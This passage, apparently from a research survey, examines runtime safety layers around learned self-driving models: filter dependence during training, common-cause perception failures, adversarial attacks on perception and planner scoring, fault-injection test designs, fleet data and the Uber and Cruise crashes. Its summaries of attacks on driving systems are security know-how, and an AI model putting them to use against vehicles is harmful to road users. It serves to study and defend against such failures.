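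The hidden weakness matters if the filter can fail. If the filter missed one hazard in ten, regardless of which network was driving, the first network would hit a pedestrian in about 0.85 per cent of runs and the second in 4.4 per cent. The experiment included only one trained network of each kind, and both received exact positions from the simulator, so the size of the effect in an end-to-end model is unknown. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) reports a similar suspicion about a lane-keeping agent, whose designers attributed its risk-taking to using the shield "as a crutch".

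### Penalising the correction

The usual remedy is to make the model pay for each correction. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles, with a barrier-function filter correcting its commands. In one version they also reduced the reward whenever the robot proposed an unsafe command, by more if the filter had to change it more. They tested each version in 1,000 random layouts. Because they ran both with and without the filter, their results show how much this safety training adds to a runtime layer:

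| Training | Failures without runtime filter | Failures with runtime filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 61.3% | 1.2% |
| Filter and safety penalty | 7.3% | 1.0% |

The penalty prevented 54 failures per 100 runs without the runtime filter but only 0.2 with it, and the 0.2 could be due to chance. The filter left almost no failures for the penalty to prevent, as the theory of an assured layer predicts. However, the filter was given the exact position of every obstacle, and the robot's motion was very simple. A driving layer that misses a quarter or more of crashes leaves much more room for training to help.

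Without its filter, the filter-only robot also failed more often than a robot trained with neither filter nor penalty, which failed in 48.6 per cent of runs. A robot trained with the penalty but no filter failed in 8.1 per cent, so the robots learned to avoid failure mainly from the penalty. Filtering during training still seems to have helped when the experimenters disturbed the robot's movements. In those tests, with no runtime filter, the robot trained with both failed in 8.3 per cent of runs and the one trained with the penalty alone failed in 12.4 per cent.

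The size of the penalty matters too. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained simulated drones to follow a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250. With a mild penalty for corrections, a drone scored 214 with its filter and 31 without it. With a penalty ten times as large, a drone scored 211 with or without the filter. The drones trained with the larger penalty still broke safety limits when the filter was off.

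### Keeping the filter or taking it away

The drone experiments also show why a developer might want to train with the filter on. A drone trained without a filter or any safety penalty scored 222 alone but only 200 with the filter added, because it kept proposing commands that the filter changed. Drones trained with the filter scored higher and moved more smoothly with it on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this by proving that, under its assumptions, a model trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as any model that respects the safety limits. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise keeps one filter throughout, so that the model learns tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections.

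Both arguments depend on the layer staying the same and continuing to work, but a car's layer changes with software updates and relies on sensors that miss things. One compromise is to withdraw the layer gradually during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents trained this way broke the safety rules less often than agents that never had a layer, but still broke them sometimes.

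GuardLTF is less exposed to this risk than a model trained by reinforcement learning behind a filter. Its penalty applies to the path that the decoder proposes, so a bad path is penalized even if a runtime rule later changes it. But the final decoder learned partly from drives in which the safeguards were active, and measuring how much it depends on them would require a test with the safeguards off.

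## When do the model and the layer fail for the same reason?

The model and the layer fail together when both rely on the same wrong information, such as a camera image, a map or a guess about another driver. In one simulated test, emergency braking prevented every crash when it had its own accurate measurement of the gap to the car ahead, but only 19 per cent of crashes when it used the same wrong measurement as the driving system. Giving the layer its own data made almost no difference when the fault was in the steering, because the layer could only brake.

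### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Engineers call one fault that defeats two safeguards together a common-cause failure. Suppose the model mishandles 1 hazard in 100 and the layer misses 1 in 100. If these failures are independent, both parts fail on the same hazard only once in 10,000. If a share s of each part's failures has a common cause, the joint rate is roughly

joint rate = s × 0.01 + ((1 − s) × 0.01)²

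| Share of failures with a common cause | Hazards on which both fail, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 10.8 |
| 50% | 50.3 |
| 100% | 100 |

Even a small proportion of shared failures can account for most joint failures. When 10 per cent of failures are shared, halving the shared failures lowers the joint rate from 10.8 to 5.8 per 10,000, while halving the layer's independent failures lowers it only to 10.4.

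The model and the layer can also fail together without a single fault causing both failures. Suppose 5 per cent of hazards appear in fog, and the model and the layer each fail on a tenth of those but on about 0.5 per cent of the others. Each then fails on about 1 hazard in 100 overall. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, both fail on about 5 hazards in 10,000, nearly all of them in fog. The covariance term in Popov and Strigini's formula accounts for this.

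Shared perception failures matter less if they are rare. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, a 2025 paper, simulates cars whose perception and driving policy can both fail on the same hazard. Safety depended mainly on how often the policy, including its safety monitors, failed to handle hazards that the car had detected in time. The policy's behaviour after a perception failure hardly mattered, because the paper assumes that such failures are uncommon. But a safety layer is best placed to prevent crashes into detected hazards, so perception failures will cause a larger share of the crashes that remain.

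### What the two parts can share

- **Sensors.** If glare blinds the only forward camera, neither part can detect a pedestrian ahead.
- **A perception network.** The layer may take its list of objects from the model's own detector. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes how an error then spreads: after a missed object the car may not slow down, and after a false detection it may make an emergency stop.
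- **A map.** Both parts may rely on the same stored or predicted road edge.
- **Training data.** Two separate networks that learned from the same recordings may both fail to recognise an overturned truck.
- **Assumptions about other drivers.** If the model and the layer both expect oncoming cars to give way, neither prepares for one that doesn't. A second sensor can't fix this.

Perception gets the most attention here because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, traditional safety monitors often take its reliability for granted.

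### A missing road edge and a perfect list of objects

GuardLTF's rule for staying on the road failed because it used the same faulty map as the planner. The rule acted in only 27 of the 113 cases where the car left the road. That count excludes any departures the rule prevented, but the basic safeguards as a whole prevented few.

The same map was much better at showing stopped vehicles. Shu and colleagues found that the planner missed the vehicle in only 8 of 261 starts from rest with a vehicle within 10 metres. A layer that reads this map can therefore be useful behind a stopped car but nearly useless at a kerb. The map doesn't represent cyclists, so a rule that relies on it alone can't brake for one.

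Giving AutoAgent0 exact object positions raised its Success Rate with SparseDriveV2 from 83.4 to 90.3 per cent, a rough measure of how much a layer could gain from better perception. Failed routes fell by about two-fifths, but *AutoAgent0* reports that collisions fell by only a quarter, from 14.5 to 11 per 100 routes. Most of the remaining collisions must therefore have had causes other than inaccurate object positions, such as poor manoeuvres or wrong forecasts of how traffic would move.

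The 6.9-point rise is not a count of common-cause failures, because only the layer received the exact positions while the driving model kept using its cameras. Some of the gain may also have come from the layer no longer braking for objects that weren't there.

### The same fault with shared and separate data

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They ran OpenPilot, which uses camera images to steer and keep its distance, in a simulator and changed its perception outputs by amounts measured in earlier studies of manipulated images. They then added emergency braking that used either the same false data or an accurate separate source. Without any safeguard, every run ended in a collision or a lane departure.

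| Fault | Accidents prevented, shared data | Accidents prevented, separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong distance to the car ahead | 19.2% | 100% |
| Wrong steering curve | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Both | 25.8% | 41.7% |

The distance fault could make a car 15 metres ahead appear to be 53 metres away. The emergency brake usually didn't trigger when it received the same false distance as the driving model, but it triggered every time when it received the true distance. This result is an upper limit on the benefit of separate sensing, since the second source made no errors.

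In the steering test, the difference between shared and separate data was about one run in 120. Emergency braking sometimes stopped the car before it left the lane, but only when a vehicle ahead triggered it. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) reports a similar result on a real Toyota Camry running OpenPilot. With the factory emergency braking switched on, an attack on the lane-centring system still made the car hit obstacles in all ten trials.

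A layer with accurate data can still respond badly. Chen and colleagues also tested a learned controller that took over using fault-free measurements. In the distance test, it prevented nearly all collisions with the car ahead, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66 per cent of runs. Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When both faults were present, a simulated human driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents. Adding command limits and emergency braking that used separate data reduced this to 52 per cent, mainly because the braking overrode the driver.

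### Weather and faulty sensors

Different types of sensor can still fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults in cameras, lidar and radar into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. Several of these can affect all three. Water can enter the sensors' housings, vibration can shift the sensors relative to each other, and faulty time stamps can make the car combine measurements from different moments.

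Combining sensors inside one network also does not provide an independent second channel. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five networks that merge camera and radar data. Moderate changes to the camera images severely degraded their object detection and distance estimates, despite the radar data. A safety layer that reads the merged output inherits these errors, but it may avoid them if it reads the radar separately.

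The same fault can have opposite effects on different models. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation* (Delcore, 2026) tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and ST-P3, under 24 conditions, including bad weather and broken sensors. When cameras failed, UniAD detected nothing, while ST-P3 detected objects that didn't exist. A layer that relied on UniAD's detections would approve almost any path, and one that relied on ST-P3's might keep braking on an empty road.

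Bad weather also reduces grip, and adding cameras does not fix that. In Chen and colleagues' steering test, a combination of driver, command limits and emergency braking using shared data prevented 47 per cent of accidents on a normal road. When they cut the road's friction by three-quarters, as on ice, the share fell to 18 per cent.

### Deliberate manipulation

An attack that fools a detector doesn't always affect the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70 per cent of the time and still had no effect on the complete driving system. Closed-loop tests are therefore necessary, but *AD²* (2026) finds that researchers have done very few on end-to-end models.

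One such test shows the value of a separate input. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, placed manipulated images in CARLA scenes and tested three driving systems. The images caused two of them, TCP and NEAT, to predict the wrong steering, but neither car left its lane. Both systems have a rule that steers towards the next GPS route point if the model's path strays too far from it, and the attacker couldn't alter the GPS data. With the rule switched off, the attack on TCP succeeded. The attack on NEAT still failed, probably because of how its controller converts the path into steering.

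This is the same kind of override that distorted some Bench2Drive scores, so a rule that blocks an attack can also discard a correct swerve. The override also protected only the steering. Attacks designed to stop the car worked on all three systems, and a layer that can only brake cannot override a false stop. The tests covered two locations in one simulated town.

A safety check inside the planner may give much less protection. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes attacks on the step in which a planner scores its own candidate paths. Manipulating objects in NAVSIM scenes raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3 to 13.6 per cent. The scoring step uses the same camera images as the rest of the planner, so one manipulation can affect both the candidate paths and the choice between them.

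Camera and lidar data can agree on an object that doesn't exist. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, added matching false objects to recorded camera and lidar data, and the detector accepted them in 342 of 400 scenes. They edited the data directly, so the result doesn't show how often an attacker could produce both signals on a real road. A phantom that passes this cross-check would mainly cause unnecessary braking, which is dangerous if another car is close behind.

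### What the remedies cost

A second sensor reduces either missed hazards or false alarms, depending on what the layer does when the sensors disagree. Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss 1 hazard in 100 and raise 1 false alarm per 1,000 kilometres, and their errors are independent. If the layer brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses 1 hazard in 10,000 but has 2 false alarms per 1,000 kilometres. If it brakes only when both do, it has almost no false alarms but misses about 2 hazards in 100.

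Cross-checks between camera and lidar are meant to avoid this choice by working out which sensor is right. In AutoAgent0, these checks and two extra detectors together reduced both collisions and unneeded stops. Attacks like Khan and Hasan's are a problem for this approach because the sensors don't disagree.

Another remedy is for the layer to treat any solid object in the car's path as an obstacle, without having to classify it. The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is a strong argument for this. According to the summary of the US investigation in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the test car detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact but kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", so it never planned a reasonable way to avoid her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory emergency braking.

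Such a layer needs some way to ignore harmless objects. Ferreira and colleagues consider it too conservative to stop for everything a laser detects, and the neuro-symbolic guard would brake for signposts without its corridor. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes a perception monitor designed to find objects missing from the main system's list while raising very few false alarms.

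GuardLTF's near-field detector wrongly reported a free road in only 3 of 1,334 test frames with a vehicle within 5 metres, but it also failed to report a free road in 18 per cent of frames with no vehicle within 10 metres. This caution is workable for a stationary car, which can wait for the next frame, but a moving car that braked every time the detector failed to confirm a free road would be undrivable.

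Calibrated perception monitors estimate how wrong a measurement could be and let the layer plan for the worst case. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested this in 54 CARLA scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with learned perception. Runtime correction made 33 of those 45 safe and kept the other nine safe. In the 12 failures, the true state lay outside the range that the method had derived from earlier data. The calibration therefore has to cover the conditions in which the car will drive.

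Monitors can also be too cautious. In the AutoAgent0 comparison, the model completed fewer routes with the uncertainty monitor than with no layer. Training a perception monitor on harsh conditions may help it recognise real problems, since Delcore found that risk predictors trained on severe conditions worked in milder ones, but predictors trained on milder conditions did not work in severe ones.

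### How to test for independence

Waiting for joint failures to occur naturally takes too long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model and the layer fail together on no more than 1 hazard in 10,000, an experimenter would need to observe about 30,000 independent hazards without a joint failure. Experimenters can instead inject faults to make failures common enough to study.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) injected faults between perception and control. They ran 18,356 simulations of a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with errors such as missed vehicles, phantom vehicles, blind areas and delays. All four raised the odds of a collision. The method suits systems that drive from a list of objects, but an end-to-end model may not have such a list, in which case the experimenter has to put the fault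 into the sensor data. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 routines for this, with four levels of severity, which an experimenter could connect to a simulator.

A test of one fault could work as follows:

1. Run each hazard four times: without the fault, with it in the model's input only, with it in the layer's input only, and with it in both. If the two parts share a sensor, the last case is the realistic one.
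2. Record whether the model alone would crash. Separately, give the layer a plan that leads to a crash on every hazard and record whether it intervenes in time. Otherwise the test would show nothing about the layer on hazards that the model handles well.
3. Multiply the two failure rates and compare the result with the share of hazards on which both fail.
4. Run the same faults on roads without hazards and count the unneeded interventions.

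Suppose a dirty camera affects both the model and the layer on 1,000 hazards, and the model fails on 200 and the layer on 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail on about 20 of the hazards. If both fail on 80, the layer catches 60 per cent of the model's failures, not the 90 per cent expected from its overall failure rate. Repeating the test with the fault affecting only one of them shows how much separate sensors could help.

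Chen and colleagues tested part of this design by comparing a fault in the driving system alone with the same fault in both the driving system and the safety layer. Nobody appears to have run the full test on a current end-to-end model. To turn the results into a crash rate, a developer would also need to know how often each fault occurs on real roads.

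## What has been learned from vehicles on public roads?

Experience on public roads is good evidence that a separate emergency brake prevents crashes, and two serious accidents show how a second controller or a fallback can go wrong. That experience doesn't yet show how much safety the layers on today's robotaxis add to the driving models, because every car in such a fleet has the layer and there is no matching fleet without one.

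### What companies say they deploy

Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the US, uses a learned generative model to propose trajectories and a separate onboard validation layer to verify them, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls this layer "AI-based". The layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, with the help of reinforcement learning and techniques inspired by generative AI. A separate layer therefore need not be rule-based, and Waymo's may be hard to inspect. It may also not be fully independent, because the foundation model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them.

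Mobileye keeps generative models out of its safety loop. According to Mobileye's *RSS explained*, its distance rules run as a deterministic layer, separate from any AI that makes driving decisions. *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) adds that a vision-language model advises the planner about unusual scenes but doesn't output trajectories. Mobileye also separates its camera perception from its lidar and radar perception, and argues that the chance of missing an object is the product of the two miss rates, which is true only if the two fail independently.

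Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes NVIDIA's software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end driving system with a parallel "classical safety stack". The CLA earned the best overall Euro NCAP score of 2025, but those tests rate the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing of the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks.

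BMW's Personal Pilot L3 lets the driver look away from the road in some motorway traffic. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it computes a separate safety constraint from each sensor channel and switches to a fallback trajectory if the car violates two or more of them. Suppose there are three channels, each misses 1 hazard in 100, and their errors are independent. Braking whenever any channel signals a hazard would miss only one hazard in a million, but it would triple the false alarms, as Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation* points out. Braking only when at least two channels signal a hazard would miss about 3 hazards in 10,000 and eliminate nearly all the false alarms.

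### The case for a single network

Wayve and Tesla argue that one large network should learn the whole driving task. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that combining rules with a learned system often gives "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that his team found it very difficult to write human values into code. According to Teslarati, he also argues that training can improve a single network as a whole, from the sensors to the controls.

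Fixed limits can also conflict with normal driving. Tesla has asked European regulators for exemptions from UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, partly so that its system can exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic. Tesla's *Article 39* examined 708 European samples in which the system did this. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. A layer that enforced the limit would have intervened every time, and whether those interventions count as false alarms is partly a legal question.

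Kendall says that safety has to be part of the network's design, and that developers can't just add data and hope that hallucinations go away. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai goes further in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying that pure end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios notes that this argument also suits Waymo commercially and doesn't settle the debate. To settle it, a company would have to compare the crashes its safety layer prevents with the harm its unneeded interventions cause, and none appears to have published both figures for its fleet.

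The designs differ less than the arguments made for them. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but it found no details of how the sub-system works. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* describes a package that combines Wayve's model with the chipmaker Qualcomm's active safety systems. Tesla's cars have automatic emergency braking that can activate while the network is driving. Both companies have also relied on people as a backup. Tesla's system requires a supervising driver, and Wayve's London robotaxis started service with safety drivers, according to AInauten's *Wayve und Uber starten Robotaxi Fahrten in London*.

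### Why fleet crash rates can't isolate the layer

Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, based on more than 100 million driverless miles. That result reflects the combined effect of the driving model, safety layer, sensors, maps and choice of streets. To measure the safety layer's contribution, Waymo would have to run similar cars on the same streets with the layer switched off, which would expose the public to the crashes the layer is meant to prevent.

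Tesla reports crash rates for human-driven cars with and without active safety features, such as emergency braking and lane-departure correction. By Tesla's figures, the cars with these features have about 50 to 70 per cent fewer major collisions on non-highway roads. The gap can't be attributed to the safety features alone, because the cars without them are mainly early Model S and Model X vehicles, which are older and probably have different kinds of drivers.

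The same problem affects Tesla's comparison of its network with human drivers. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions on non-highway roads than people driving Teslas with active safety features. The comparison separates road types but doesn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and drivers choose when to turn FSD on. Tesla therefore describes the results as associations, not causal estimates.

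Developers can make the missing comparison in simulation by testing the same planner with and without the safety layer. *SafetyNet* (2021) did this with a learned planner intended for real cars. Its fallback layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but increased passive driving by 29.5 per cent. With the layer on, collisions were close to zero regardless of how mature the planner was, so a better planner had few left to prevent. Companies could also take situations where the layer intervened on the road and replay them in simulation with it switched off, although the results would depend on how realistically the simulated traffic behaved.

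### Emergency braking with a human driver

Automatic emergency braking is the best-studied runtime layer on public roads, because carmakers have sold many similar cars with and without it. Tesla cites a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found about 50 per cent fewer police-reported rear-end crashes in cars with the feature. Tesla also cites a 2025 analysis by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of carmakers and the US government, which found a reduction of 46 per cent for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 per cent for those from 2021 to 2023.

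Researchers have to allow for some cars driving more, or in heavier traffic, than others. One method compares how often a car hits the vehicle ahead with how often it is hit from behind, which its own automatic emergency braking can't prevent. Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead in 100 crashes and are hit from behind in 100, while cars with it hit the vehicle ahead in 48 and are hit from behind in 100. The estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead is then 52 per cent. If sudden braking makes a car more likely to be hit from behind, this method exaggerates the benefit.

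The results for pedestrians are weaker. PARTS found 9 per cent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. In an earlier study, the Insurance Institute found 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no evidence of a benefit in the dark without street lighting.

These figures are good evidence that a simple layer can work in real traffic despite imperfect sensors. They don't predict what share of a learned model's crashes the layer would prevent, because the model makes different mistakes from human drivers. People often hit the car in front because they aren't looking, a mistake that emergency braking is well suited to correct. A driving model doesn't look away from the road, so a larger share of its crashes may involve objects that the braking system also misses.

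### Emergency braking with a learned driver

Tesla's counts of emergency-braking activations give a rough idea of how much work a learned driver leaves for such a layer. These are the rates per million miles in 2025:

| Road type | North America, human | North America, FSD | Europe, human | Europe, FSD with Tesla's test drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 119 | 31 | 113 | 8 |
| Arterial | 176 | 34 | 304 | 7 |
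| Urban collector | 231 | 44 | 454 | 119 |
| Local access | 344 | 56 | 654 | 683 |

In North America, emergency braking activated 74 to 84 per cent less often with FSD than with a human driving. That could mean FSD gets into fewer dangerous situations, but supervising drivers may also brake or take over before the emergency system acts. The counts also don't separate justified activations from false alarms.

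The European figures partly test whether supervisors prevent some activations in North America, because Tesla trains its test drivers in Europe to intervene as little as possible. On local roads in Europe, FSD's activation rate was about the same as human drivers'. This fits the idea, but the rate comes from only 37 activations in about 54,000 miles and mixes several software versions. On highways and arterial roads, the European rates with FSD were even lower than the North American ones, but they come from only five activations in total.

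### Two brakes in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever the test system was driving. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, Uber did this because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the car's brake module had no way to prioritize between the two systems if both requested braking.

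Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. According to the board's report, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour in the other three, compared with about 63 kilometres per hour in the actual crash. This is strong evidence that the disabled layer could have saved her life, but it comes from the manufacturer's own simulation of one crash and can't be used to estimate how many false alarms the layer would have added to Uber's tests.

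Uber's own system also had a rule to prevent false alarms: after detecting an emergency, it waited one second before braking, to confirm the hazard or let the human operator take over. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 19 metres per second and the pedestrian was roughly 23 metres away. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 7 metres per second, ignoring any delay in the brakes. Instead, the system began to slow the car only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was looking away from the road for most of the final seconds.

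The two controllers did conflict, but disabling one of them removed the only automatic protection that didn't depend on Uber's software. If both systems can only request braking, the car could follow the stronger request, though it would then brake for false alarms from either system. Setting the priority is harder when one system requests braking and the other requests swerving, so designers need to do it before the car drives.

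### A pull-over in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 11 kilometres per hour.

According to Cruise's recall filing the following month, the system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which triggered the pull-over. The company recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. The pull-over was part of Cruise's driving system rather than a separate layer around an end-to-end model. However, a separate layer with the same fallback could make the same mistake.

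Pulling over was the worst available choice in this case, although it is often sensible because a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash. A safety check on the pull-over path would have helped only if the system had detected that someone was under the car. After an impact, a fallback should therefore move the car only when there is evidence that moving is safe. If the system can't identify what the car has hit, the car should normally stay where it is until a person has checked.

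### What standards and rules require

The most specific rules concern emergency braking. The US standard FMVSS 127, adopted in 2024, requires emergency braking systems to respond to vehicles and pedestrians, including in the dark. It also tests for false alarms. For example, the car must not brake hard when driven over a steel plate. These tests set minimum requirements for both braking when needed and avoiding false alarms, but only in a few fixed situations.

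ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics and software, sets how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function, on a scale from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. It doesn't require a separate layer around a driving model. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* assigns ASIL B to all the requirements of a basic voting mechanism similar to BMW's. It also says each channel must keep its original level of integrity, so having a backup doesn't justify building either channel less carefully. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector failing to recognise an unusual object.

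Other rules apply to the whole vehicle or to the company. UN Regulation 171 restricts what a driver-assistance system may do, whatever kind of software controls it. Mobileye (2026) reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD spent a year reviewing the company's processes, policies and safety responsibilities under Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, and recommended its safety management system for approval. The audit does not show how many crashes Mobileye's runtime layer prevents.
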